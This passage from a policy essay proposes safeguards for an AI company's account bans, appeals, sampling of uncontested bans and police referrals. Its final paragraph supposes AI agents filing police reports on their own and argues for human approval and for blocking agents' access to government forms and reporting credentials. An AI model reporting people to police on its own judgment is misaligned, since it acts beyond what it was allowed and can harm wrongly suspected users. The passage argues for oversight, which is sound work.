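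As with voters, the company should notify users before banning them unless the harm is urgent. The notice should name the rule and identify the messages that broke it, leaving out only details that would help someone evade detection. Banned users should be able to download their own work, except files that are illegal or dangerous. A person who hasn't seen the first reviewer's conclusion should decide the appeal, and should be able to ask for outside evidence, such as proof that the user recruits security staff. After a fault like the one on 5 June, the company should grant all related appeals without making users apply again.

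Because so few users appeal, the company should also investigate a random sample of uncontested bans. Investigating 1,000 of them would show whether the error rate is closer to 0.4 or 11 percent, provided the investigators could resolve nearly all of them. The company should separate the results by the reason for the ban, since a ban for living in an unsupported country is unrelated to a ban for planning a crime.

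A police referral needs much stronger safeguards. Two trained people should agree on a written statement of whom the user may hurt and why they think it could happen soon. They should look for evidence outside the flagged conversation, or record why the danger is too urgent to wait for it. The referral should include the context, possible innocent explanations and the share of past referrals that proved correct, so that officers don't mistake a suspicion for a finding. If the company later learns that it was wrong, it should send a correction to every agency that received the referral and tell the user once it is safe to do so.

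The company should keep cases just below the referral threshold open for a fixed period, set a date to review them again, and search for new accounts. It should also ask the police for the outcome of each referral and publish the totals, including how many flagged accounts its staff reviewed and how many referrals led officers to a real threat.

No AI system should be able to report a person to the police unless a named employee has approved that report. Developers can enforce this by blocking agents from government forms during tests and by denying them access to the credentials for official reporting channels. Police websites could help by sending each reporting company a confirmation request, which a person there must answer before the tip goes further.
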